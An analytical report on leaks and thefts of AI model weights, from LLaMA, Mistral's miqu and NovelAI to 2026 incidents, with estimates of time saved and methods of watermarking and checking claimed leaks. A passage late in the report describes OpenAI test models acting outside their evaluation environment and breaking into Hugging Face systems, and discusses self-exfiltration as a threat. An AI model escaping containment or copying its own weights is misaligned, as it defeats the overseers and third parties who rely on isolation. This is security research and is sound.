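The actual harms in the letter are much milder than the predicted ones. The senators reported that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. In another early case, users prompted a Discord chatbot built on the 13-billion-parameter model to produce hate speech. Its maker said he had downloaded the weights legitimately. Of these three examples, only the Tinder one can plausibly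 be attributed to the leak.

Some experts thought the fears were misplaced. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped to build a widely used spam filter, said in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that spammers had much cheaper methods than language models. He ran a company that built open models, so he had an interest in the outcome. His argument is stronger for bulk spam than for the personalised messages that Ladish had in mind, which a person would otherwise have to spend time writing. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation. He did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, since the models were less capable than the largest closed ones.

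Little harm was documented in the first months, but as with GLM-5.3, this is only weak evidence that little occurred, because the model used can't be identified from a phishing message. Later misuse is even harder to attribute to the leak, because from July a fraudster could have used a better model that Meta had published deliberately.

### How many months the leak saved

Without the leak, people whom Meta had not approved would have had to wait for an open-weight model of the same quality. Manning thought the wait would have been short. In June he argued that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models, because a better one, Falcon 40B, was already available. The Technology Innovation Institute, which is backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released Falcon 40B on 25 May, 83 days after the leak, so by that measure the leak saved these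 people 2.7 months.

But Falcon was probably not as good as the largest LLaMA. In its later paper on Llama 2, Meta reported an MMLU score of 55.4% for Falcon 40B, compared with 63.4% for LLaMA-65B and 57.8% for LLaMA-33B. Meta was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but the difference from LLaMA-65B is large. The first open-weight model that clearly matched LLaMA-65B was Llama 2, whose largest version scored 68.9%. Meta released it for commercial use on 18 July, 137 days after the leak.

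The leak therefore probably saved about four and a half months for people who wanted the largest model, and about three months for those who would have been content with Falcon's quality. Academics with a good chance of approval gained less, perhaps a few weeks.

The estimate could be too high, because another recipient might well have leaked the weights within weeks, given how many people had applied. In that case, this particular leak saved very little time. The estimate could also be too low, because the leak may have made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2 by showing how much people would build on its models and by leaving it with less to protect. If so, an equivalent open-weight model might have come later than July without the leak.

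The wait was short partly because LLaMA was cheap to reproduce from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.02 million processor-hours to train the 65-billion-parameter model. At the $1.50 to $2 an hour that hobbyists were paying in March 2023, that training would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million, which many companies and governments could afford. Meta had also published its method and trained only on data that others could obtain. The leak gave outsiders the results of a training run that several other organisations were able to match within months.

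## The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024

In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers published the weights of a model that the company had never released publicly. Mistral, based in Paris, publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. It had shared this one with only a few selected customers, whereas the LLaMA leak had started in a research programme that took applications from the public.

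### From an anonymous upload to a confirmation

On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reports that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The upload contained three quantised versions of a model with about 70 billion weights. Their sizes in the file list of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* are 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up about 140 gigabytes, so even the largest file held fewer than six bits per weight.

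Miqu Dev did not explain where the model came from. According to the software company Second State (2024), the page revealed little except that the model used Mistral's prompt template, the fixed format for giving a chat model instructions. Users also noticed that "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantised". The model did well in their tests, and many suspected it was Mistral Medium, a closed model that Mistral had been selling access to since 11 December. Others thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company had released its best open-weight model, Mixtral, as a torrent. None of this was strong evidence, because anyone can copy a template or choose a name that hints at Mistral.

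Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the origin on 31 January. He wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to start working with those customers quickly. The main stage of training ended the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

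Mensch never said that the model was Mistral Medium, although Second State notes that many people took his post as a subtle confirmation. The two models had similar scores, but Mensch called the leaked one old, so it was more likely an early version or a close relative of the model Mistral was selling.

### What the watermark could and could not do

A watermark in a model's weights is a pattern of small changes that the developer can detect and that barely affects the model's behaviour. Mensch did not describe Mistral's watermark or say whether it differed between customers. If all customers receive the same mark, it shows only that the model is Mistral's. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that proof of ownership establishes that someone broke the licence, but not who. To trace a leak, the developer has to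 mark each customer's copy differently.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe one way to do this. The developer selects some rows from the table of weights that turns tokens into numbers. It scrambles them with a secret key, different for each user, to form a matrix $M$. It also computes a matrix $A$ from relationships between weights that should survive attempts to disguise the model. It then adjusts the selected rows slightly so that

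$$A M^{\top} \approx 0.$$

When a copy leaks, the developer repeats the calculation with each user's key and with random scramblings. The right key stands out because its result is unusually close to zero.

Liu and colleagues instead give each customer a code, for example eight digits between 0 and 5. The developer trains one small add-on for each possible digit in each position, 48 in total, and merges the eight that spell a customer's code into that customer's copy. This allows $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, combinations without further training. Fewer are usable, because the codes must differ enough to expose customers who average their copies together to blur the marks. The developer can later read the code by giving the model secret trigger phrases. In tests on five models, this identified the right customer up to 100% of the time when the testers had the weights, and at least 98.8% when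 they had only the model's outputs.

Both schemes are newer than the leak, so they are a poor guide to how well Mistral's watermark worked. Guo and colleagues report that theirs survives quantisation and further training, but they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion weights and considered earlier methods too fragile. Mistral may not have needed its watermark to identify the source, because it had given the model to only a few customers and the one responsible could have admitted it. Mensch knew within three days that the leaker worked for a customer, but he did not say how Mistral had found out.

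Like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, even a perfect watermark identifies only whose copy leaked. The customer would still have to work out which employee took the file. The watermark also doesn't stop anyone from copying, running or altering the model. It can prevent a leak only by deterring it, which requires a potential leaker to know about the watermark, expect Mistral to trace the copy and fear the consequences.

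### Mistral's response

No sanction is publicly known. Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* mentions a dismissal, a lawsuit or a cancelled contract. Any of these could have happened privately.

Mistral publicly treated the leak almost as a joke. Mensch suggested an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the model's page, and Miqu Dev accepted it. Meta had sent takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, but The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed, and they were still on Hugging Face more than a year later.

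A takedown would probably have achieved little. In a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked the site to remove the model out of respect for Mistral. Another promised to upload it again if it disappeared, and a third was already sharing it by torrent. Mistral also had less to lose than Meta, since the model was old and Mensch could use the attention to hint at better ones. But this kind of response hurts a developer that relies on deterrence, because the next employee who considers leaking a model has no example of anyone being punished.

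Other people soon built on the leaked files. The user 152334H converted the largest one back to 16 bits per weight as *miqu-1-70b-sf*. This could not restore the precision lost in quantisation, but it put the model into a format that standard training software could use. The model's page lists 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, which combine its weights with those of other models. 152334H had attached a licence that prohibited merging without permission, which led to an argument on Hugging Face about whether anyone could license a leaked model.

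Mistral was able to withdraw its closed model, which it retired on 16 June 2025 (Mistral AI, *Mistral Medium 1.0*). A year later, the commercial hosting service Featherless AI still listed the leaked model (Featherless AI, *miqu-1-70b-sf*).

### How the leaked model compared with others

Much of the early excitement came from one community test. A user called N8 Programs ran the model on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, and reported a score of 83.5, which they said was better than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4 (post reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). In the Hugging Face thread *Is the difference really significant?*, a user who had repeated the test several times reported slightly lower scores, between 82.7 and 83.2. Another user cited the benchmark's paper, in which scores typically varied by about 3% between runs. That is about 2.5 points at this score, so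 a narrow lead on this test is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Other community tests produced weaker results. One user found that the model came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and solved about 61% of the programming problems in another benchmark. In a test based on German data-protection exams, it answered 17 of 18 questions correctly, while Mixtral answered all 18. Overall, The Decoder reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral in most early tests and beat Mistral Medium in some.

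Two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, allow a broader comparison. MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which LLaMA-65B had scored 63.4%, and GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems. The leaked model's scores come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which tested 152334H's converted version. The Decoder gives the approximate score for Mistral Medium, and Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* gives the score for Llama 3. The rest are from a table by Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba.

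| Model | Availability on 28 January 2024 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 69.8% | 54.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Medium | Closed | About 75% | – |
| miqu-1-70b | Leaked | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Not yet released | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Not yet released | 79.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 86.4% | 92.0% |

Different testers produced these numbers with different settings, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful. The leaked model scored about five points higher than Mixtral on MMLU and about seven points lower on GSM8K, so it was a modest improvement at best. It was far weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than ten months earlier and which, according to Epoch AI, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year. The leak therefore did not give uncontrolled users the capabilities of the best closed models,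 though some excited posts at the time suggested that it nearly had.

### When an open-weight model caught up

Llama 3 70B is an obvious candidate for the first open release as good as the leaked model. Meta (2024) published it on 18 April, 81 days after the leak, and reported that human raters had judged it favourably against Mistral Medium. Its MMLU score was four points higher than the leaked model's. By this measure, the leak gave people access to a model of this quality 2.7 months earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

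But Alibaba had matched the leaked model much earlier. Qwen (2024) dates the release of the Qwen1.5 series to 5 February, eight days after the leak. The largest model then available, Qwen1.5-72B, beat the leaked model on both benchmarks in the table. Qwen also found its chat version on a par with Mistral Medium on two tests of conversation. It averaged 8.61 on MT-Bench, and Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) had reported 8.6 for Mistral Medium.

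The best estimate is therefore that the leak saved about a week. These results are open to doubt because Qwen ran its own tests and the two conversation benchmarks use language models as judges. If the results are wrong, the upper limit is the 2.7 months to Llama 3. For some uses the leak may have saved no time, because an earlier Qwen model of the same size was already available.

The result hardly changes if the leaked file was Mistral Medium itself. Mistral opened access to that model on 11 December 2023. The leak came 48 days later and Qwen1.5 came out after 56 days, so the leak would have shortened Mistral Medium's lead by only a seventh. The effect is small because Mistral Medium was not a frontier model and several organisations could already train something similar. A leak of GPT-4 on the same day would have saved much more time.

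### Customers who hold the weights

Many companies do not want to send confidential data to an outside service. They prefer to run a model on their own machines, which requires a copy of the weights. The model stays closed to the public, but the developer no longer has sole control over who can access the weights.

As with LLaMA's many recipients, each extra person who can copy the file adds to the risk of a leak. If 50 people at the developer can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the risk is about 5% a year. If 20 customers each give access to 10 of their own staff, the total rises to 250 people and the risk to about 22%. These numbers are invented, and assuming that everyone is equally likely to leak probably understates the risk, because the developer does not hire or vet its customers' employees and may not see the logs of who copied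 what. A thief can also target the customer with the weakest security.

Mistral continued to offer customers access to its model weights after the leak. Four weeks after Mensch's confirmation, Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) announced the company's new flagship, Mistral Large, and ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. It also offered to install Mistral's models in customers' own environments "with access to our model weights". Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, noted that this model's weights were not open, but that customers could host it themselves on as few as four graphics processors.

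More customers may want such copies as large models become cheaper to run. Liu and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. They expect developers to license such models to many customers at once, and warn that customers who hold the weights can extract and resell them.

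A developer can limit the damage from a leak by giving customers something less valuable than its best model. The copy that leaked in January 2024 was old and heavily quantised, and its successor was already on sale, which is largely why Mistral could make light of the leak. A leak of Mistral Large from a customer a month later would have been more serious.

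## The NovelAI theft of 2022 and models posted days before release

In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and pictures, and within days its image model was circulating online. Whoever broke in had no legitimate access to the weights, unlike the people who started the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, so this was a theft, although the company and its users usually call it a leak.

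### What the intruders took and how it spread

Anlatan, the US company that runs NovelAI, launched the service's image generator on 3 October 2022. Anlatan built it by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text, on anime-style images. NovelAI's community manager told Nieman Lab that the improvement over Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E "can be scary". So many people tried the service that it had to pause for emergency maintenance.

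On 6 October the company announced that someone had hacked its GitHub repository and that source code had leaked. Two months later it was still unclear how the intruders had got in.

The announcement was about code, but the company's takedown notices leave little doubt that the weights leaked too. A Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, quotes two notices that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about "leaked checkpoint" files, which contain saved weights. The user who posted the quotations was anonymous and was trying to support an accusation, but also linked to the notices in Lumen, a public archive of such complaints. On 30 November Anlatan (2022) told GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's project contained links to the stolen software and a copy of NovelAI's internal server code.

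The stolen model was easy to use almost immediately. The developer AUTOMATIC1111 maintained a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion. According to the log kept by the Chinese user guide novelai.dev, he added support for hypernetworks (small add-on networks that adjust a model's output) after the theft, which allowed the program to work with the stolen model. By 11 October the program also had a setting that made its pictures close to those of the official service, so NovelAI's paying customers had the model to themselves for only about a week. Users had found the day before that the program would start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory, so hardware was not a major obstacle.

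Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned AUTOMATIC1111 from its Discord community. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, explained in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque* that the company did not support stolen code. AUTOMATIC1111 denied stealing any code.

Efforts to remove the files had some effect. On 19 October novelai.dev reported that download links were failing and asked readers to share backups if they could. Six weeks later Anlatan's notice to GitHub listed the offending project and 23 copies of it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider such removals a significant barrier for many casual users, but not for motivated ones. SurpassHR uploaded a 4.27-gigabyte copy of NovelAI's model to Hugging Face, in *ModelBackup*, with the description "NovelAI Leak", and it was still there about two years later.

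### How the stolen model outlived the original

By then NovelAI had newer models. Its third version, released on 15 November 2023, had a newer architecture and produced larger pictures than the stolen first version, according to the community guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3*. The latest model listed in NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* is V5, which the company designed itself and trained for 268,000 processor-hours. NovelAI published the weights of its first model in August 2024, according to the file dates in its *nai-anime-v1-full*. It calls this its "oldest anime model" and allows research and personal use.

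The stolen weights also survived inside other models, because users merged them. Two models that started from the same version of Stable Diffusion have the same layout, so a user can combine them by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_A + \alpha\,w_B,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of model B goes into the mixture. This takes minutes and needs no training data. The result often has some of the abilities of both parents, and other people can merge it again. If someone mixes the stolen model half and half with another, and a third person does the same with the result, a quarter of the final weights' values still comes from NovelAI. A site that blocks known files by their digital fingerprints won't recognise the merged file, because nearly every number in it has changed.

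The common claim among users that most anime models of that generation descend from NovelAI's is mostly folklore. The evidence is disputed even for Anything V3, one of the best known. The person who posted Anlatan's notices on the model's Hugging Face page claimed that the publisher had confessed to infringement, while others called the post spam and pointed out that the notices did not concern that model.

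In principle, comparing weights can reveal whether a model is a merge of two others. If it is a simple merge of models A and B, each of its weights differs from A's by the same fraction of the difference between A and B. Anyone can now make this comparison using the weights NovelAI published. The test becomes much harder after several rounds of merging with unknown models, or after further training. Bengio and colleagues note that there are methods for inferring a model's ancestry, but that mapping the open-weight ecosystem thoroughly would take large projects.

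This also makes it hard to say how much time the theft saved. It saved at most 22 months, the time until NovelAI published the weights itself, and probably no more than a few. The lower figure is more likely because Stable Diffusion was already public, NovelAI had launched its own version only six weeks after that release, and the company publicly described its improvements within days of the theft. Mostaque believed the company had already planned to open-source them the following week. A better estimate would need the date of the first equally good open model made without the stolen weights, but the obvious candidates may contain those weights.

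### How close a precedent NovelAI is

An outsider took the weights of NovelAI's closed commercial model and published them while the model was still valuable, which is what people fear will happen to a frontier model. NovelAI's model was new and, for one style of picture, among the best available, whereas LLaMA and the leaked Mistral model were well behind the closed frontier when they got out. NovelAI objected at once and kept sending notices for weeks, but people continued to use the model.

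But Anlatan, NovelAI's developer, was 16 months old and much easier to steal from than a frontier developer should be. The intruders apparently reached the weights through a code repository, or found both in the same place, which suggests that the company had done little to isolate its most valuable files. Too few details of the break-in are known to be sure.

The file was also tiny. At four bytes per weight, 4.27 gigabytes is just over a billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K2 has. On a connection of 100 megabits per second it takes

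$$\frac{4.27 \times 10^9 \times 8}{10^8} \approx 340 \text{ seconds}$$

to copy, or less than six minutes. A one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours at the same speed, which gives a developer more chance to notice. And a thief who wanted the model for personal use could run it at home.

The financial stakes also differed. Mostaque said that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours at $4 each, or $600,000, and NovelAI only had to build on the result. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A more valuable model attracts more capable thieves, but its owner can also afford much better protection. The NovelAI case is therefore good evidence of what happens to weights after a thief publishes them, but it is little help in estimating how likely such a theft is at a large developer.

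### Open models that appeared early

Model weights sometimes leak shortly before the developer plans to publish them. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's newsletter, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, reported that the model had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. If the report is right, a model close to the frontier had leaked. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models that Epoch AI was tracking at its release, with the same index score as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

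The leak probably gave few people even one full day of early access. At two bytes each, the model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which takes 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

The case of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is less clear. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025 as one of its first open-weight models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Four days earlier, a post on X had pointed to what looked like the model's files on Hugging Face. After skadamat shared the post in *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, commenters argued about whether OpenAI had uploaded the files by accident or on purpose.

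OpenAI joked about the incident in its release announcement. In one sample prompt, a user tells the model that "some details" about it have leaked and asks it to work out how many experts it has per layer. (Experts are blocks of weights, only a few of which process any given token.) This confirms that technical details got out, but it does not establish that anyone obtained a complete, working copy, and if nobody did, the incident did not give anyone earlier use of the model.

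Mostaque acknowledged that Stable Diffusion's weights had similarly leaked after Stability AI released them to academics. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records that 4chan users reportedly had the model before its public release and were using it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. From 22 August, anyone could download it.

| Open-weight model | Appeared early | Official release | Days gained | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at official release |
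|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | By 17 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 | At least 5 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 71 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 4 at most | o4-mini (16 April 2025) | 111 days |

The comparison with o4-mini comes from OpenAI, which found gpt-oss-120b as good or better on several tests. Even if all the early files were complete, the lag would have fallen only from 71 days to 70 for Llama 3.1 and from 111 to 107 for gpt-oss-120b. These changes are far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the lag. They are small because each developer had already decided to release the weights, so a leak could only bring the date forward.

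A leak could do more damage if the developer was still using the time left before release. Z.ai's security partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3 before its weights came out, and a leak on the first day would have taken away all of that time. A leak could also prevent the developer from delaying or cancelling the release. In October 2022 Stability AI was withholding version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion while its developers considered what Mostaque called "edge cases of danger", and a leak would have made the weights public before they had decided whether to release them. If developers begin to hold back open-weight models for longer on safety grounds, early leaks will matter more than they have so far.

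### Whether anyone has confirmed a theft

Bengio and colleagues, who distinguish theft from leakage, write that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". Most of the cases so far are compatible with this. The LLaMA and Mistral weights were leaked, as were Stable Diffusion's, at least by Mostaque's account. The early appearance of gpt-oss-120b looks more like a mistake by OpenAI than a theft, and nobody has publicly explained how Llama 3.1 got out.

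NovelAI is an exception if the sentence covers every kind of AI model. The company announced the break-in, and its legal notices describe the distribution of its model without permission. No court or outside investigator confirmed what the intruders took, but requiring that would be a very strict standard, since the owner is normally best placed to recognise its own files.

The more natural explanation is that the statement doesn't cover models like NovelAI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks, and its passage on theft is about expensive closed models. A generator of anime pictures is neither general-purpose nor an expensive closed model. If the statement means only that nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading general-purpose model's weights by the end of 2025, it is consistent with everything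 known about NovelAI.

Even this narrower statement doesn't rule out thefts that nobody has detected or disclosed. The NovelAI theft became public because the files were circulating and the company announced the break-in. A government that stole a frontier model for its own use would have good reason to keep it off the internet. The developer might never find out, or might prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

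## Incidents of 2026 in which no frontier weights are known to have escaped

In 2026, outsiders used a restricted frontier model without permission, and Chinese laboratories collected answers from several other frontier models on a very large scale. Neither incident is publicly known to have given anyone the models' weights.

### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum started using it. Bloomberg News reported this two weeks later (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The group used a Discord channel for gathering information on unreleased AI models, and proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. It got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor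 (Fortune, 2026). The group therefore had access to the model as early as the 40 or so organisations Anthropic had picked, and before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did, as Tech Brew (2026) noted of the agency.

Anthropic gave its own account on 14 August in a periodic report on the risks from its models, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate answers for training, had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program call a model. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

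The two accounts probably describe one breach. Both involve contractors and a vendor's systems, and Bloomberg's story ran on 21 April, exactly two weeks after 7 April.

The contractors had access to the model without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. They did not get the weights, so Anthropic could end that access by cancelling a key.

For two weeks, though, Anthropic did not use this control because it did not know that it needed to. The biological classifiers also blocked nothing on the vendors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that it probably had other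 gaps it didn't know about.

The harm from the breach appears to have been small. According to Bloomberg, the group used Mythos Preview regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of biological misuse low. thezvi (2026) agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* but considered distillation the greater worry. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model. One person with a key and a short script could collect that many in two weeks, at about 700 a day, but there is no sign that anyone did.

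A more hostile group could have done lasting damage in the same two weeks. Cancelling a key doesn't disable exploits already built with it, and in mid-April Anthropic's partners had barely begun to patch. An access breach can therefore shorten defenders' head start even if no one steals the weights.

### OpenAI's test models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models acted outside their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Neither company has reported that any model's weights moved.

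OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models and described another as a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The models' actions reached an outside company, but by OpenAI's account no outsider controlled the models.

Hugging Face was a worrying target because so many developers keep weights there. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion took place over a single weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but it was still checking whether partners' or customers' data had been affected. Anyone can download most of the weights on the site, so a thief would gain little by taking them. The exceptions are files that a developer has uploaded privately, for example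 shortly before an open release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have no obvious reason to store their closed models there.

The incident also shows that open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company.

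A model that can get out of a test environment might one day copy its own weights to outside hardware, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic lists this among eight ways its models could cause catastrophic harm. The company argues that it would probably detect and contain an attempt, but thezvi was not convinced that it could reliably stop future models. Nobody has reported a case of self-exfiltration, and the July incident shows only that the isolation of a test environment, one of the obstacles to it, can fail.

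### The Numbat upload and how to check a claimed leak

In November someone uploaded a model called "Numbat" to Hugging Face and said it was a checkpoint (a file of saved weights) from Anthropic. Many people doubted the claim, and neither Anthropic nor any independent test is known to have confirmed it.

Anyone can upload a file and call it a frontier model, and even a large file is little evidence that it is one. The Society for Ridiculous Models' *vacuum-16t* is tagged "joke", "large" and "record". In *Irresponsible*, a complaint on Hugging Face, Aleem objected to a gigantic model that contained only zeros, and someone replied that this was the point of the experiment.

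Some checks require only the files. A file full of zeros or random numbers is easy to spot, because training leaves patterns in the weights. A more convincing fake would be an existing open-weight model with a new name and perhaps some extra training to make it write like Claude. To catch this, testers can compare the numbers with those of published models. If two models come from independent training runs, the correlation between $N$ pairs of corresponding weights should typically be about

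$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

or 0.0003 for ten million pairs. A lightly retrained copy would have a correlation close to 1. But a forger can reorder the units within a layer, which moves the numbers around without changing what the model does. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a model is new.

Another way to check a claimed leak is to test its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers of closed models charge by the token and tell customers how many each request used, so a genuine copy of a released model should give the same counts. If it doesn't, the claim is probably false. A match is weaker evidence, since someone could have reconstructed the tokeniser without having the weights.

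Next, testers can run the model and compare its answers with those of the real one. They should do this on their own machines with no internet connection, because a demonstration on someone else's website could be passing the questions to the real model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Moonshot of doing something similar by forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

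Asking the model who made it is also useless, because a model trained on Claude's answers may have learned to call itself Claude. Shared mistakes are better evidence. When two unrelated models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option about a third of the time by chance, and they do so rather more often in practice because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A genuine copy should agree with the original almost every time, and a distilled model might fall somewhere in between.

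A claimed leak of an unreleased checkpoint is harder to verify because the public has nothing to compare it with. The best evidence is the model's ability. A forger can fake a name, a file size or a writing style, but not the ability to solve new and difficult problems that no known open-weight model can solve. An upload that solved such problems would be either a leak or a new open-weight model, and defenders would have to respond to both in much the same way.

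Testers should combine several checks, because false claims are probably much more common than real leaks. Suppose that one claim in a hundred is genuine, and that a check passes every genuine model and 5% of fakes. The chance that an upload which passes is genuine is only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 17\%.$$

A second check that is just as good, and independent of the first, raises it to 80%. These numbers are only illustrative.

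Developers have often settled whether a leak was real. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the 2024 leak within days, and Anlatan claimed NovelAI's model as its own in its takedown notices. A developer's silence is much weaker evidence, because it might be ignoring an obvious hoax or might not want to publicize a real leak.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The developers, it wrote, got round this with thousands of fraudulent accounts, stolen keys and resellers, or bought records of other people's conversations. Anthropic gave totals for five of them:

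| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all 92 days. Alibaba's total is by far the largest, but DeepSeek collected at more than half Alibaba's average rate during the two weeks Anthropic measured. Anthropic's other two cases involve SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which ran a reselling service through a shell company.

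The totals are a poor measure of how much ability the developers copied. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. But Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba turned Claude's written-out reasoning into training data for three generations of the company's Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7.

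Anthropic competes with all of these companies, outsiders can't check its logs, and its report doesn't include replies from any of the companies it accuses. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA that six China-based firms had run such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the problem, but it is only partly independent support because the agencies may have relied on information from the American developers.

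### Why distillation copies only part of a model

In distillation, a developer collects requests $x$ and the original model's answers $y$, and then adjusts the weights $\phi$ of its own model to make those answers more probable. In mathematical terms, it minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)}\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The original model, or teacher, affects the result only through the answers in this sum. If no request draws out a skill, the new model, or student, can learn it only indirectly.

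A closed model's service also withholds a lot of useful information. At each step the teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token, but the student usually receives only the chosen token. Claude also gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which is why several of the campaigns put so much effort into extracting the full text. The student's size and earlier training also limit what it can learn.

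Even 151 million exchanges are a modest amount of text for training a large model. At 1,000 tokens per answer, they would total 151 billion tokens, about a ninth of what Meta used to train the largest LLaMA in 2023. Distillation on this scale can greatly improve a model that is already capable, but it can't replace building that model in the first place.

Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. The report gives no figures for this, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

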